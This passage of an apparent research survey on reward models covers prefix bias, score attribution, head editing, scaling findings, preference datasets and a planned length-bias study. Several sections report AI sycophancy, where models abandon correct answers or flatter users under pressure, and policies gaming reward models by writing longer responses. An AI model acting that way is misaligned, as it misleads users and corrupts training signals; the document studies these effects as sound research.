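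Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) ran an even simpler test in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of responses and measured how often a reward model prefers a response with one prefix to the *same* response with another, which should be half the time. They also measured how much accuracy changes when the better and worse responses have different prefixes.

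A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model trained on votes from a legal-advice forum ranked 79% of ordinary response pairs correctly. It scored a response higher with "I am a woman." added to the start than without it 98.8% of the time. Adding this prefix only to the worse response in each pair cut accuracy by 18 percentage points, so the prefix often outweighed the difference in advice. Adding "I am black." to the worse response cut accuracy by 15 points.

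Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the preference data. When they asked the base models which response was better, each had its own pattern of preferences between prefixes. After training on forum votes, all of them favoured "I am a woman." Reward models trained on HH-RLHF, where a machine wrote the responses, preferred no prefix. Training on copies of the data with random prefixes greatly reduced the effect on accuracy, and training with prefixes about race also helped with prefixes about gender.

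This seems to conflict with the evidence that values come from the base model. A likely explanation is that the two studies measure different preferences, and the data contain more information about one than the other. People on advice forums often mention who they are, so a reward model can learn from votes to respond to such statements. Few preference pairs indicate whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", so the reward model keeps the base model's leanings on that question.

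### Taking a score apart

Tests on text reveal what changes a score but not how the model computes it. The last step is easy to inspect, because an ordinary reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final hidden state h. The hidden state is itself a sum. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds the results of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, uses this to split the score:

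$$r = w\cdot h + b = w\cdot h_{\text{start}} + \sum_{j} w\cdot c_j + b$$

Here w is the list of weights in the head, b is a constant and c_j is what block j adds to the hidden state. If a block contributes 2 points to the plain account of the sky and 0.5 to the technical one, 1.5 points of the gap between them come from that block. Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows how the gap develops through the network.

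Nadaf applied this to two 8-billion-parameter reward models with 32 layers and 64 blocks each. In a Skywork model, the gap between chosen and rejected responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores, this happened earlier and varied more from pair to pair. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of pairs in both models.

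A block's contribution is a number, which doesn't show what the block detected. A sparse autoencoder can supply descriptions by rewriting the hidden state as a sum of a few active features. If feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i, it contributes f_i(w·d_i) to the score. Suppose the technical account of the sky activates a "precise terminology" feature with strength 3 and an "unexplained terms" feature with strength 2. If w·d_i is 0.2 for the first feature and −0.5 for the second, they contribute 0.6 and −1.0.

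*SAFER* (2025) uses such features to find what a finished reward model responds to in safety data. *IR³* (2026) adds a penalty for reconstruction errors along w, so that the autoencoder concentrates on features that affect the score.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build a sparse autoencoder into the reward model. They train it on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discard the layers above and attach a scoring head to the autoencoder's features. Ordinary preference training then sets the head's weights and adjusts the remaining Llama layers, while the autoencoder stays frozen. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

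GPT-4o named the features by reading texts that activate them. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. But the names can be imprecise. The texts for a feature named "ethical considerations" include a routine offer to answer further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

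The design does not seem to reduce accuracy. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model, though the difference could be due to chance. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random initial weights lowered the score to 68.4. Two versions built from a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the comparison includes no ordinary reward model of that size.

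### Do the parts cause the score?

A block can contribute a lot to a score without the score depending on it. To check, Nadaf replaced one block's output for the chosen response with its output for the rejected one, reran the rest of the network and measured how much the score changed. Contributions did not predict these effects. Across blocks, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward block contributed most, at 5.6 points, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping the first changed the score by 30 points.

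Nadaf's explanation is that later parts of the network can compensate for a missing block but not for damage to the earliest layers. This doesn't easily account for the last block, because only a rescaling step comes after it. That block may add nearly the same amount to both responses. If so, swapping it would change little even if its contribution were large.

The evidence is also thin, since Nadaf tested only one pair for each of three qualities in each model. Swapping all 64 blocks for a single pair took about 30 minutes on one processor. The library's ready-made bias tests have only one to three pairs each, so a researcher would need to supply more. Even so, these results show that a list of large contributions can't replace an intervention.

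Interventions on the head have been more successful. Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly moved for other responses. The head is linear, so changing the weight was certain to change the score whenever the feature was active. The result therefore shows that the feature was active mostly on good responses to safety prompts, as it should have been.

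*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edited the heads of eight existing reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, to correct specific errors. It used pairs of a good response and a flawed one of similar length and structure. In one kind of pair, the flawed response gives legal advice without the necessary caveats. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the careful response in only 21% of these pairs.

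For each kind of flaw, they took the pairs that a reward model got wrong and averaged the difference between the two hidden states. This gives a direction that fools the model. They then subtracted from w the part that lies along such directions:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where P picks out that part and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, one for confident tone and one for accuracy, and the head's weights are 2 and 1. A good response with the values (1, 3) scores 5 and a flawed one with (3, 1) scores 7. If confident tone is the misleading direction and α is 1, the weights become 0 and 1, and the scores become 3 and 1.

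This requires no gradient training. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 86% on the kinds of flaw that Liu, Bo and colleagues targeted, compared with 70% for the better of two fine-tuning methods. It stayed at about 80% on other kinds of flaw. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the average rose from 56% to 62%, but about half of that gain came from a single model, and some scores fell, including one model's accuracy in mathematics, which dropped from 36% to 29%.

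The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. Any value above 1 reverses the weight instead of removing it, so in the example above, the edited model would penalise a confident tone even in a correct response. These results are causal evidence that the directions affect the scores of fixed pairs. They don't show whether a policy trained on an edited reward model would stop producing the flaw or find another way to raise its score. Nadaf lists this among the experiments still to be done.

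## Which findings from small models hold for large ones?

Some limits of preference learning are mathematical and hold for models of any size. For example, a single score cannot represent a cycle of preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Most other findings are measurements, and those made on small models may not hold for large ones. Some results do carry over, but comparisons across sizes don't support a general claim that scale is irrelevant.

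### What small reward models fail to learn

*WorldPM* provides the widest comparison, using reward models trained on forum data. Wang and colleagues used the same preference pairs and learning rate for every model size, and showed each model each pair once.

With more data, models of every size tested got steadily better at detecting deliberately flawed responses, such as well-written answers to a different question. A researcher could therefore have found this trend using only the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

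Six other tests had objectively correct answers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at basic coding and at following precise instructions, but got worse on harder coding and science questions as training went on. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Someone who studied only the smallest model would have concluded that models learn nothing about correctness from forum votes.

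Size also affects how much a reward model relies on response length. Early in training, the forum models correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about level and the second rose slowly. More data and more parameters both weakened the link between a response's length and its score. A small or briefly trained reward model may therefore exaggerate a length bias in its data.

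This bias matters once a policy trains on the scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smallest reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With the largest, response lengths were much more stable. The policy also got its best score on a chat benchmark that corrects for style, and did about 3 percentage points better on competition mathematics. The choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding performance.

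Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model also tended to collapse. Averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses, and squeezing extreme rewards into a fixed range, extended stable training from 350 updates to 950. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures or a KL penalty. That test used a different policy, so the reward model's size may not be the only reason. Still, methods that small laboratories invent to stabilise training may be unnecessary with larger reward models.

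Reward models that reason before judging also improve with size. The RM-R1 models that Chen and colleagues built from instruction-tuned Qwen models averaged 73.9 on three benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion. Training also improved the larger models more. Ordinary reward models in the same comparison don't always improve with size. The InternLM2 models averaged 73.9 at 7 billion parameters and 73.6 at 20 billion. Size may help most when a model has to work out the right answer before it can judge, which would also fit the forum models' results on correctness.

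### Do tastes depend on size?

The forum models did not improve in the same way at predicting tastes. Wang and colleagues tested them on votes by Chatbot Arena users, ratings by HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and choices by GPT-4. At every model size, the loss did not keep falling with more forum data, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. This is the best evidence that part of preference learning does not depend on scale.

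The researchers suspect that what the models learned conflicts with what scores well on the tests. Larger models are less influenced by style, while many people and AI judges favour long, heavily formatted responses. After a correction for length and three kinds of formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, so differences in style had hidden the benefit of size. This explanation is incomplete, because the correction hardly changed the results for HelpSteer2 and didn't make additional training data useful.

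Noisy labels are another possible cause. If only 65% of people chose the more popular response in every pair, a perfect reward model would have a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so a larger model could do only slightly better than a small one.

But noise can't fully explain the flat result, because reward models trained on other data did improve with size on the same Arena votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models on 26 million carefully selected pairs, and accuracy on the votes rose from 65.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.6% at 8 billion. The flat result therefore seems to reflect what models can learn about chatbot users' tastes from forum votes, and may not apply to tastes in general.

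### When better data makes up for size

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs. Annotators checked some of the labels using search engines and other tools. The researchers trained a reward model and looked for pairs it misjudged. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. After eight rounds, automatic filters selected pairs from the rest of the collection.

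The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 but still scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. How the training pairs were selected mattered more than how many there were. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting dataset brought no improvement. About 290,000 selected pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

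Better data narrowed the gap between small and large models but did not close it. On RewardBench 2's factual questions, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 58.2, and the one with 8 billion scored 79.8. When the wrong response was longer or more heavily formatted than the right one, the smaller model's accuracy was 54.8% and the larger model's was 70.1%.

The forum models show a similar limit, with extra preference data making up for smaller size in spotting flaws but not in identifying correct answers. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on forum votes and then on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. In one test of deliberately flawed responses, it ranked 86.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 83.1% for a 72-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2. On difficult multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the smaller model scored 66.5% and the larger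 one 70.2%.

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained reward models with as few as 400 million parameters. Pan started from ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. The reward model reads both responses and then fills in the blank in a sentence about which is better. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and compared them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on the original RewardBench.

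| | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400-million-parameter specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One 400-million-parameter model for everything | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| 70-billion-parameter reward model | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The specialists do well only if someone already knows the kind of request. They also have an advantage over ordinary reward models because they see both responses at once, but they don't produce the separate scores that PPO needs. A very small model can make narrow judgements well, but Pan's results don't show that it can replace a general reward model.

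### Does sycophancy grow with size?

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, is the best-known problem that may get worse as models grow. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts early tests by Perez and colleagues in which larger language models repeated the user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern in newer models, with larger models often more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly, objected to each answer with a remark such as "That's wrong! Try again." and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Averaged over 11 different objections, Qwen3-32B switched 22.5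 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found the opposite in 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Here the user suggested a wrong answer in the same message as the question. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, although a wrong suggestion lowered every model's accuracy. The most damaging wording, "We think the answer is", cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points.

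The difference between the tests may explain the conflict. When a user objects to an earlier answer, a very small model may simply repeat itself, which looks like firmness. When a user suggests an answer along with the question, a model with unreliable knowledge may copy the suggestion. Both behaviours could reflect a small model's lack of ability more than an attitude towards the user.

Other evidence is just as divided on whether larger models are more sycophantic. Most of the image-reading models in *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) became more sycophantic with size. Among the small open image-reading models tested in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), larger ones were less sycophantic, and size explained 93% of the variation. *SyPS* (2026) reports that text models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differ widely in how strongly social cues affect them, so size alone predicts this effect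 poorly.

Recent models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each model, on average, agreed with and flattered users. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, even though models have become far more capable. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because newer models also differ in their training.

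The evidence is more consistent for inherited values, where the difference between Llama and Gemma models generally widened as they got larger.

### A small result that carried upward

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a toy experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that normally wrote about six bold headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. They then used DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81, with nearly every word becoming a heading, because the model had learned to write more headings rather than to write three.

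They proposed that quality could work the same way, so that a model could learn from the difference between a weak response and a weaker one. To test this, they started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. A small model wrote every chosen response, an even smaller one wrote every rejected response, and no judge checked which was better.

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average score of Tülu 3 after DPO |
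|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | Several models | 63.0 |

The original data required responses from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of judgements by GPT-4o. Data from the best pair of small models worked as well, although the model that wrote the chosen responses was only about as good as Tülu 3 itself.

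Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. We can picture each model as an arrow, with a perfect model pointing due north. DPO moves the student towards the chosen model's arrow and away from the rejected model's. If the chosen model points closer to north than the rejected one, this push is partly northward, even when both models are worse than the student. The two models' errors also push the student sideways, but with many dimensions these errors rarely line up with the student's own. Training for too long can still teach the student these errors.

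The method doesn't work for every pair of models. The benefit grew with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a scale of 1 to 5, then levelled off. Training Tülu 3 to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse.

The open model family *Olmo 3* (2025) later adopted the method, combining such pairs with pairs that a GPT model had judged. The two kinds of data improved different abilities. In the pairs made with the method, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, so the chosen responses were no longer weak. Olmo 3 is therefore evidence for learning from a difference in quality, but weaker evidence for learning from weak models.

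Blank and colleagues found that DPO also had a side effect, raising the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave way to objections from 12% to 32%. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs raised the rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 0.6%. Yet the chosen responses did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones. In 15 further runs with different pairs of models, the trained model became more sycophantic when the model that wrote the chosen responses was much more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected responses. DPO can apparently transfer a difference between two models even when no single pair of responses shows it.

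The improvement in quality has also been hard to reproduce. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three got worse, and the others improved much less than with data from many models, if at all. One likely reason is that style gives away the label. If the two models use a feature such as headings in fractions p and q of their responses, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

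$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p - q|$$

If 80% of one model's responses have headings and 30% of the other's do, guessing which model wrote a response from whether it has headings is right 75% of the time, so DPO can lower its loss by learning about headings. Using more models to write the responses partly solved this problem for most students.

### From a small result to a prediction

The table compares small- and large-scale results for the same problems. Most of the larger models have 72 billion parameters or fewer, so even the large-scale results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

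| Problem | Small-scale result | Large-scale result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting deliberately flawed responses | Improves with more forum data at 1.5 billion parameters | Also improves at 72 billion |
| Judging correctness | No improvement on six tests at 1.5 billion | Improvement on all six at 72 billion |
| Predicting tastes from forum votes | No lasting improvement with more data at 1.5 billion | None at 72 billion |
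| Rewarding length | A 7-billion-parameter reward model leads to longer responses | A 72-billion-parameter one keeps lengths much more stable |
| Scoring equally good answers alike (RewardBench 2's Ties) | 34.0 at 0.6 billion | 72.9 at 8 billion |
| Giving way to an objection | A low rate for Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5 times that rate for Qwen3-32B |
| Adopting a wrong answer suggested with the question | More common in small models | Less common, but still present |
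| Learning from the gap between two weak responses | Headings rise from 6 to 81 in a 3-billion-parameter model | Average score rises from 57.2 to 63.4 in an 8-billion-parameter one |

Measurements at several sizes within one model family, such as Huang and colleagues' runs with Pythia, can support a prediction about a larger model. A researcher should fit a trend to the smaller sizes and write down the prediction before training the larger model.

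Published scores are enough to try this without training any models. Each prediction in the next table comes from a straight line fitted to the benchmark average against the logarithm of model size.

| Reward models | Sizes used to fit the line (billions) | Prediction | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 | 80.5 at 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3 | 1 and 3 | 81.4 at 8 billion | 85.8 |
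| RM-R1, from instruction-tuned Qwen | 7 and 14 | 82.5 at 32 billion | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models | 7 and 14 | 92.0 at 32 billion | 81.5 |

Two of the predictions are close, one is more than 4 points too low, and one is more than 10 points too high. Extrapolating from only two sizes is especially risky because two points can't show whether the trend curves. Chen and colleagues had three sizes and extended their trend line to 72 billion parameters, but didn't train a model of that size to check it. Even a good prediction for the next size up doesn't justify a much longer extrapolation. The Qwen3 line rises by about 2.5 points per doubling and would pass the maximum score of 100 before 2 trillion parameters, so it must flatten before then.

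A researcher should also report the floor, the size below which models learn nothing about the problem. On RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions, the Skywork models built on Llama scored 45.6 at both 1 and 3 billion parameters, then 66.2 at 8 billion. Someone with only the two smaller models would have concluded that size made no difference. But the 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 scored only 49.1, so the floor varies with the base model. A researcher can check for a floor by having the base model answer the test questions itself. If it can't, its failure to judge other models' answers is weak evidence about the preference data.

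A study can also need a minimum amount of data. Gao and colleagues' proxies learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reproduce the full rise in sycophancy.

Finally, a study should report whether it varied the size of the reward model, the policy or the models that generated the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* varies only the reward model's size, so it can't show whether a 72-billion-parameter policy would exploit a reward model of its own size as the 7-billion-parameter policy did. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes doesn't answer the question either. A small laboratory could test it directly by training policies of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same three sizes, in all nine combinations.

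## Which datasets, models and software are shared?

Many small studies don't need new annotators because public datasets contain millions of comparisons. Anyone can also download models and programs that learn from these comparisons. It is harder to find a dataset that records the information needed to answer a particular question. For example, a dataset with one label per pair can't show how often people disagree, however large it is.

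### Ten collections of comparisons

The table's counts for HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment come from Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for the two HelpSteer datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Languages | Individual judgements kept? | Licence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | 115 annotators | English | No | MIT | Responses from weak early models |
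| Summarisation comparisons | 92,858 training pairs | OpenAI's contractors | English | One per row, some with a confidence rating | Reddit's terms restrict the posts | One narrow task |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | GPT-4 | English | No human judgements | MIT, but OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use | GPT-4's errors and tastes |
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 preference pairs | 3–5 annotators per pair | English | Yes | CC BY 4.0 | Small, with disputed pairs removed |
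| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | English and 13 others | Up to three per pair, with reasons | CC BY 4.0 | Disputed pairs removed |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | English | Yes | ODC-BY | Small for training a reward model |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 people | 99% English | Yes | CC BY 4.0 for human text, non-commercial for model text | Responses express similar values |
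| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 people in five countries | 66% not English | Yes | CC BY 4.0 | Deliberately varied responses, unlike a policy's usual ones |
| Arena votes | About 55,000 in one release | Visitors to the site | Many, mostly English | One vote per conversation | Varies by release | Voters reward formatting and punish refusals |
| Skywork's collections | 80,000 public pairs, and 26 million behind the later models | Mostly AI models | Mostly English | No | Varies by source | Overlap with other datasets |

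MultiPref is the best starting point for studying disagreement over a single pair because it still contains the disputed pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference is larger, but Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement. They kept the three judgements of each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. Agreement on the remaining data, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89. HelpSteer2's preferences reached 0.88 after a similar filter, but its individual ratings reached only 0.39, so much of the agreement probably comes from the filter.

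The sample records on the download page for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* show each annotator's score and a short reason for it, but nothing that identifies the annotator. A researcher can see that three people disagreed but can't track any one annotator across comparisons. Community Alignment and PRISM allow this tracking, though the typical PRISM annotator made only 19 comparisons.

The summarisation comparisons suit experiments on optimisation, because a small policy can write thousands of summaries quickly. *HelpSteer2* (2024) suits reward models that predict ratings, because its annotators had a written definition of every point on the scale. HelpSteer3-Preference covers the most languages, and Community Alignment adds Hindi.

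### Measuring a dataset before relying on it

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, proposed comparing preference datasets by scale, label noise and information content. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and 55,000 Arena votes.

To measure the effect of dataset size, they trained on growing portions of each dataset. Extra data helped most with PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling raised accuracy by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. Reaching 95% of the final accuracy took at least half of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 10% to 25% of those in HH-RLHF. On RewardBench, extra data often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. PKU-SafeRLHF was the best dataset for safety at every size, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

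Shen and colleagues reversed labels at random to measure sensitivity to noise. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, which Shen and colleagues consider robust. However, a model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of that ends up at 55%, only 5 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

The figures are higher because a reward model with enough data can still rank a pair correctly when fewer than half the labels are randomly reversed. The reversals shrink the score gaps, as they do with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, but the majority stays the same. Shen and colleagues saw the gaps shrink in their models, whose predictions moved towards 50% as noise increased, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. Calibration even improved on one test, because the models trained on clean labels had been overconfident.

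They measured a pair's information content by how different its two responses were, and called the pair informative if the similarity between the responses' embeddings was below 0.8. HH-RLHF had many more near-duplicates than UltraFeedback. Yet choosing informative pairs often helped only the 350-million-parameter model, and made little difference at 1 billion parameters or more.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model to score both responses in every pair from five datasets. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 preference data, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then built a mixture, UltraMix, from pairs whose labels agreed with the reward model, most of which had well-written prompts. Models trained on an early version did worse at coding and following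 instructions than models trained on the Tülu 3 data, so they added more coding, instruction-following and mathematics pairs.

The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data. After DPO, it gave average scores that were 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on all eight models tested. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, so this result is relevant to small laboratories. But a disagreement with the reward model doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The reward model was itself trained on a mixture of preference datasets, and filtering with it may remove legitimate tastes along with mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues published their annotations for every pair, so other researchers can try different filters without repeating the scoring.

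### Models in several sizes

Pythia is still useful for studying how results change with model size because its models differ in little else, although they are weak by current standards. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 saved versions of each. Huang and colleagues added supervised, reward and PPO models for summarisation at three sizes, with four random seeds of each, for a total of 36 models.

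Ai2's Olmo models are newer, and Ai2 also publishes their training data and versions saved between the stages of training. A researcher can therefore start from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, as Djuhera and colleagues did with Olmo 2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters.

The Skywork-Reward-V2 series has eight finished reward models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on two base families. Christian and colleagues saved their Gemma and Llama reward models every 1,000 updates, which makes these better for studying how preferences develop during training. Popular reward models are less varied than they seem. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. A correlation across those 20 models is therefore based on far fewer than 20 independent cases.

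### Software

TRL, from Hugging Face, is the usual starting point for work on one processor. It covers supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and GRPO. OpenRLHF is designed to spread reinforcement learning over several processors, and it uses a separate, fast program to generate the responses. Ai2's Open-Instruct is the natural choice for extending work on Tülu or Olmo, and Djuhera and colleagues used it for all their DPO runs.

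GPT-NeoX began as a library for pretraining very large models. The non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the company SynthLabs added reward models, DPO and KTO to it, and reported that it ran 30% to 40% faster than TRL on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. As a check, they retrained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and got an average benchmark score of 63.5, compared with 62.5 for the original. The library's own developers made the speed comparison around the time of Llama 3.1, so it may no longer hold. GPT-NeoX is built to run on thousands of processors, so a study on one processor would gain little from it.

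For control tasks, the imitation library implements learning from comparisons of short clips, in the style of Christiano and colleagues. Simulated annotators can make the comparisons, and simple tasks run on an ordinary computer. Researchers should record the exact version of any library they use, since a bug like the one Li found can make separate runs identical.

### What is still missing

The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences for models. But Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore can't trace a finished model's habit back through every human choice that shaped it, or see which batches of data its developers discarded. They can study models such as Olmo 3 more fully, because the preference data is public, but AI systems made the judgements in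 that data.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss. Skywork's 80,000 pairs include some from HelpSteer2, so HelpSteer2 is not an independent test of a model trained on them. The Tülu 3 data overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, which takes some prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With a Llama model, UltraMix's largest gain over the Tülu 3 data was 6.5 points, on TruthfulQA. Overlap may not be the cause, because training on UltraFeedback alone raised the TruthfulQA score much less than training on the Tülu 3 data did. A rerun without the shared prompts would show whether it is. Searching for long runs of shared words finds copied prompts but not paraphrases.

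Licences limit the use of text and judgements from commercial models. *HelpSteer* (2023) cites a clause in OpenAI's terms against using its models' output to develop competing models, and questions whether data judged by GPT-4 can truly be open. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used responses from 17 models that allow commercial use, and replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in the conversations. Shen and colleagues left out every dataset derived from Reddit because of restrictions in its terms of service.

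Sharing preference data can put participants' privacy at risk. Studying one person's preferences requires an identifier that links their choices, and checking whom a dataset represents requires traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. Combined with a written remark about a job or an illness, these could identify someone even without their name. A researcher who republishes such data can leave out any written reasons and personal traits that the study doesn't need.

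### A worked study: does a length bias survive training?

Annotators tend to choose the longer of two responses. A reward model could pass on this tendency, weaken it or exaggerate it.

Wang and colleagues give some evidence that the training data affect a reward model's length bias. They trained two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one on HelpSteer3's English pairs and one on its multilingual pairs. Both ranked a short correct response above a short wrong one about 85% of the time. When the wrong response was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model and 78% for the multilingual one. The two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts, languages and annotators, so the cause of this gap is unclear. A smaller experiment can vary only the length bias in the pairs.

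**Data.** In the summarisation comparisons, chosen summaries are only slightly longer than rejected ones, with medians of 32 and 30 tokens. The researcher removes pairs of equal length and sets aside 5,000 pairs for testing, keeping all summaries of the same post on one side of the split. From the remaining pairs, the researcher selects three training sets of 30,000 without changing any labels. Annotators chose the longer summary in 30% of pairs in the first set, 50% in the second and 70% in the third. Each set should have the same mix of small and large length differences. To respect Reddit's terms, the researcher can publish the pairs' identifiers instead of the posts.

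**Main measurement.** Selecting pairs this way multiplies the odds that the longer summary wins by the same factor, whatever the summaries contain. Between the 30% and 70% sets, the factor is (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.4, which corresponds to a shift of log 5.4 = 1.69 in the score gap. If G is the average score of the longer summary minus that of the shorter one, over the same test pairs, then

$$\text{survival} = \frac{G_{70} - G_{30}}{1.69}$$

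A ratio of 0 means the reward model learned none of the bias, 1 means it reproduced the bias in full, and anything higher means it amplified it. Before comparing models, the researcher should correct each one for overconfidence with a single constant, fitted on held-out pairs with the same balance as its training set. Even then, the ratio is only a rough measure, because one score per summary can't reproduce the shift exactly. For example, if a long summary scored 1.69 above a medium one, and the medium one 1.69 above a short one, the long one would score 3.38 above the short one.

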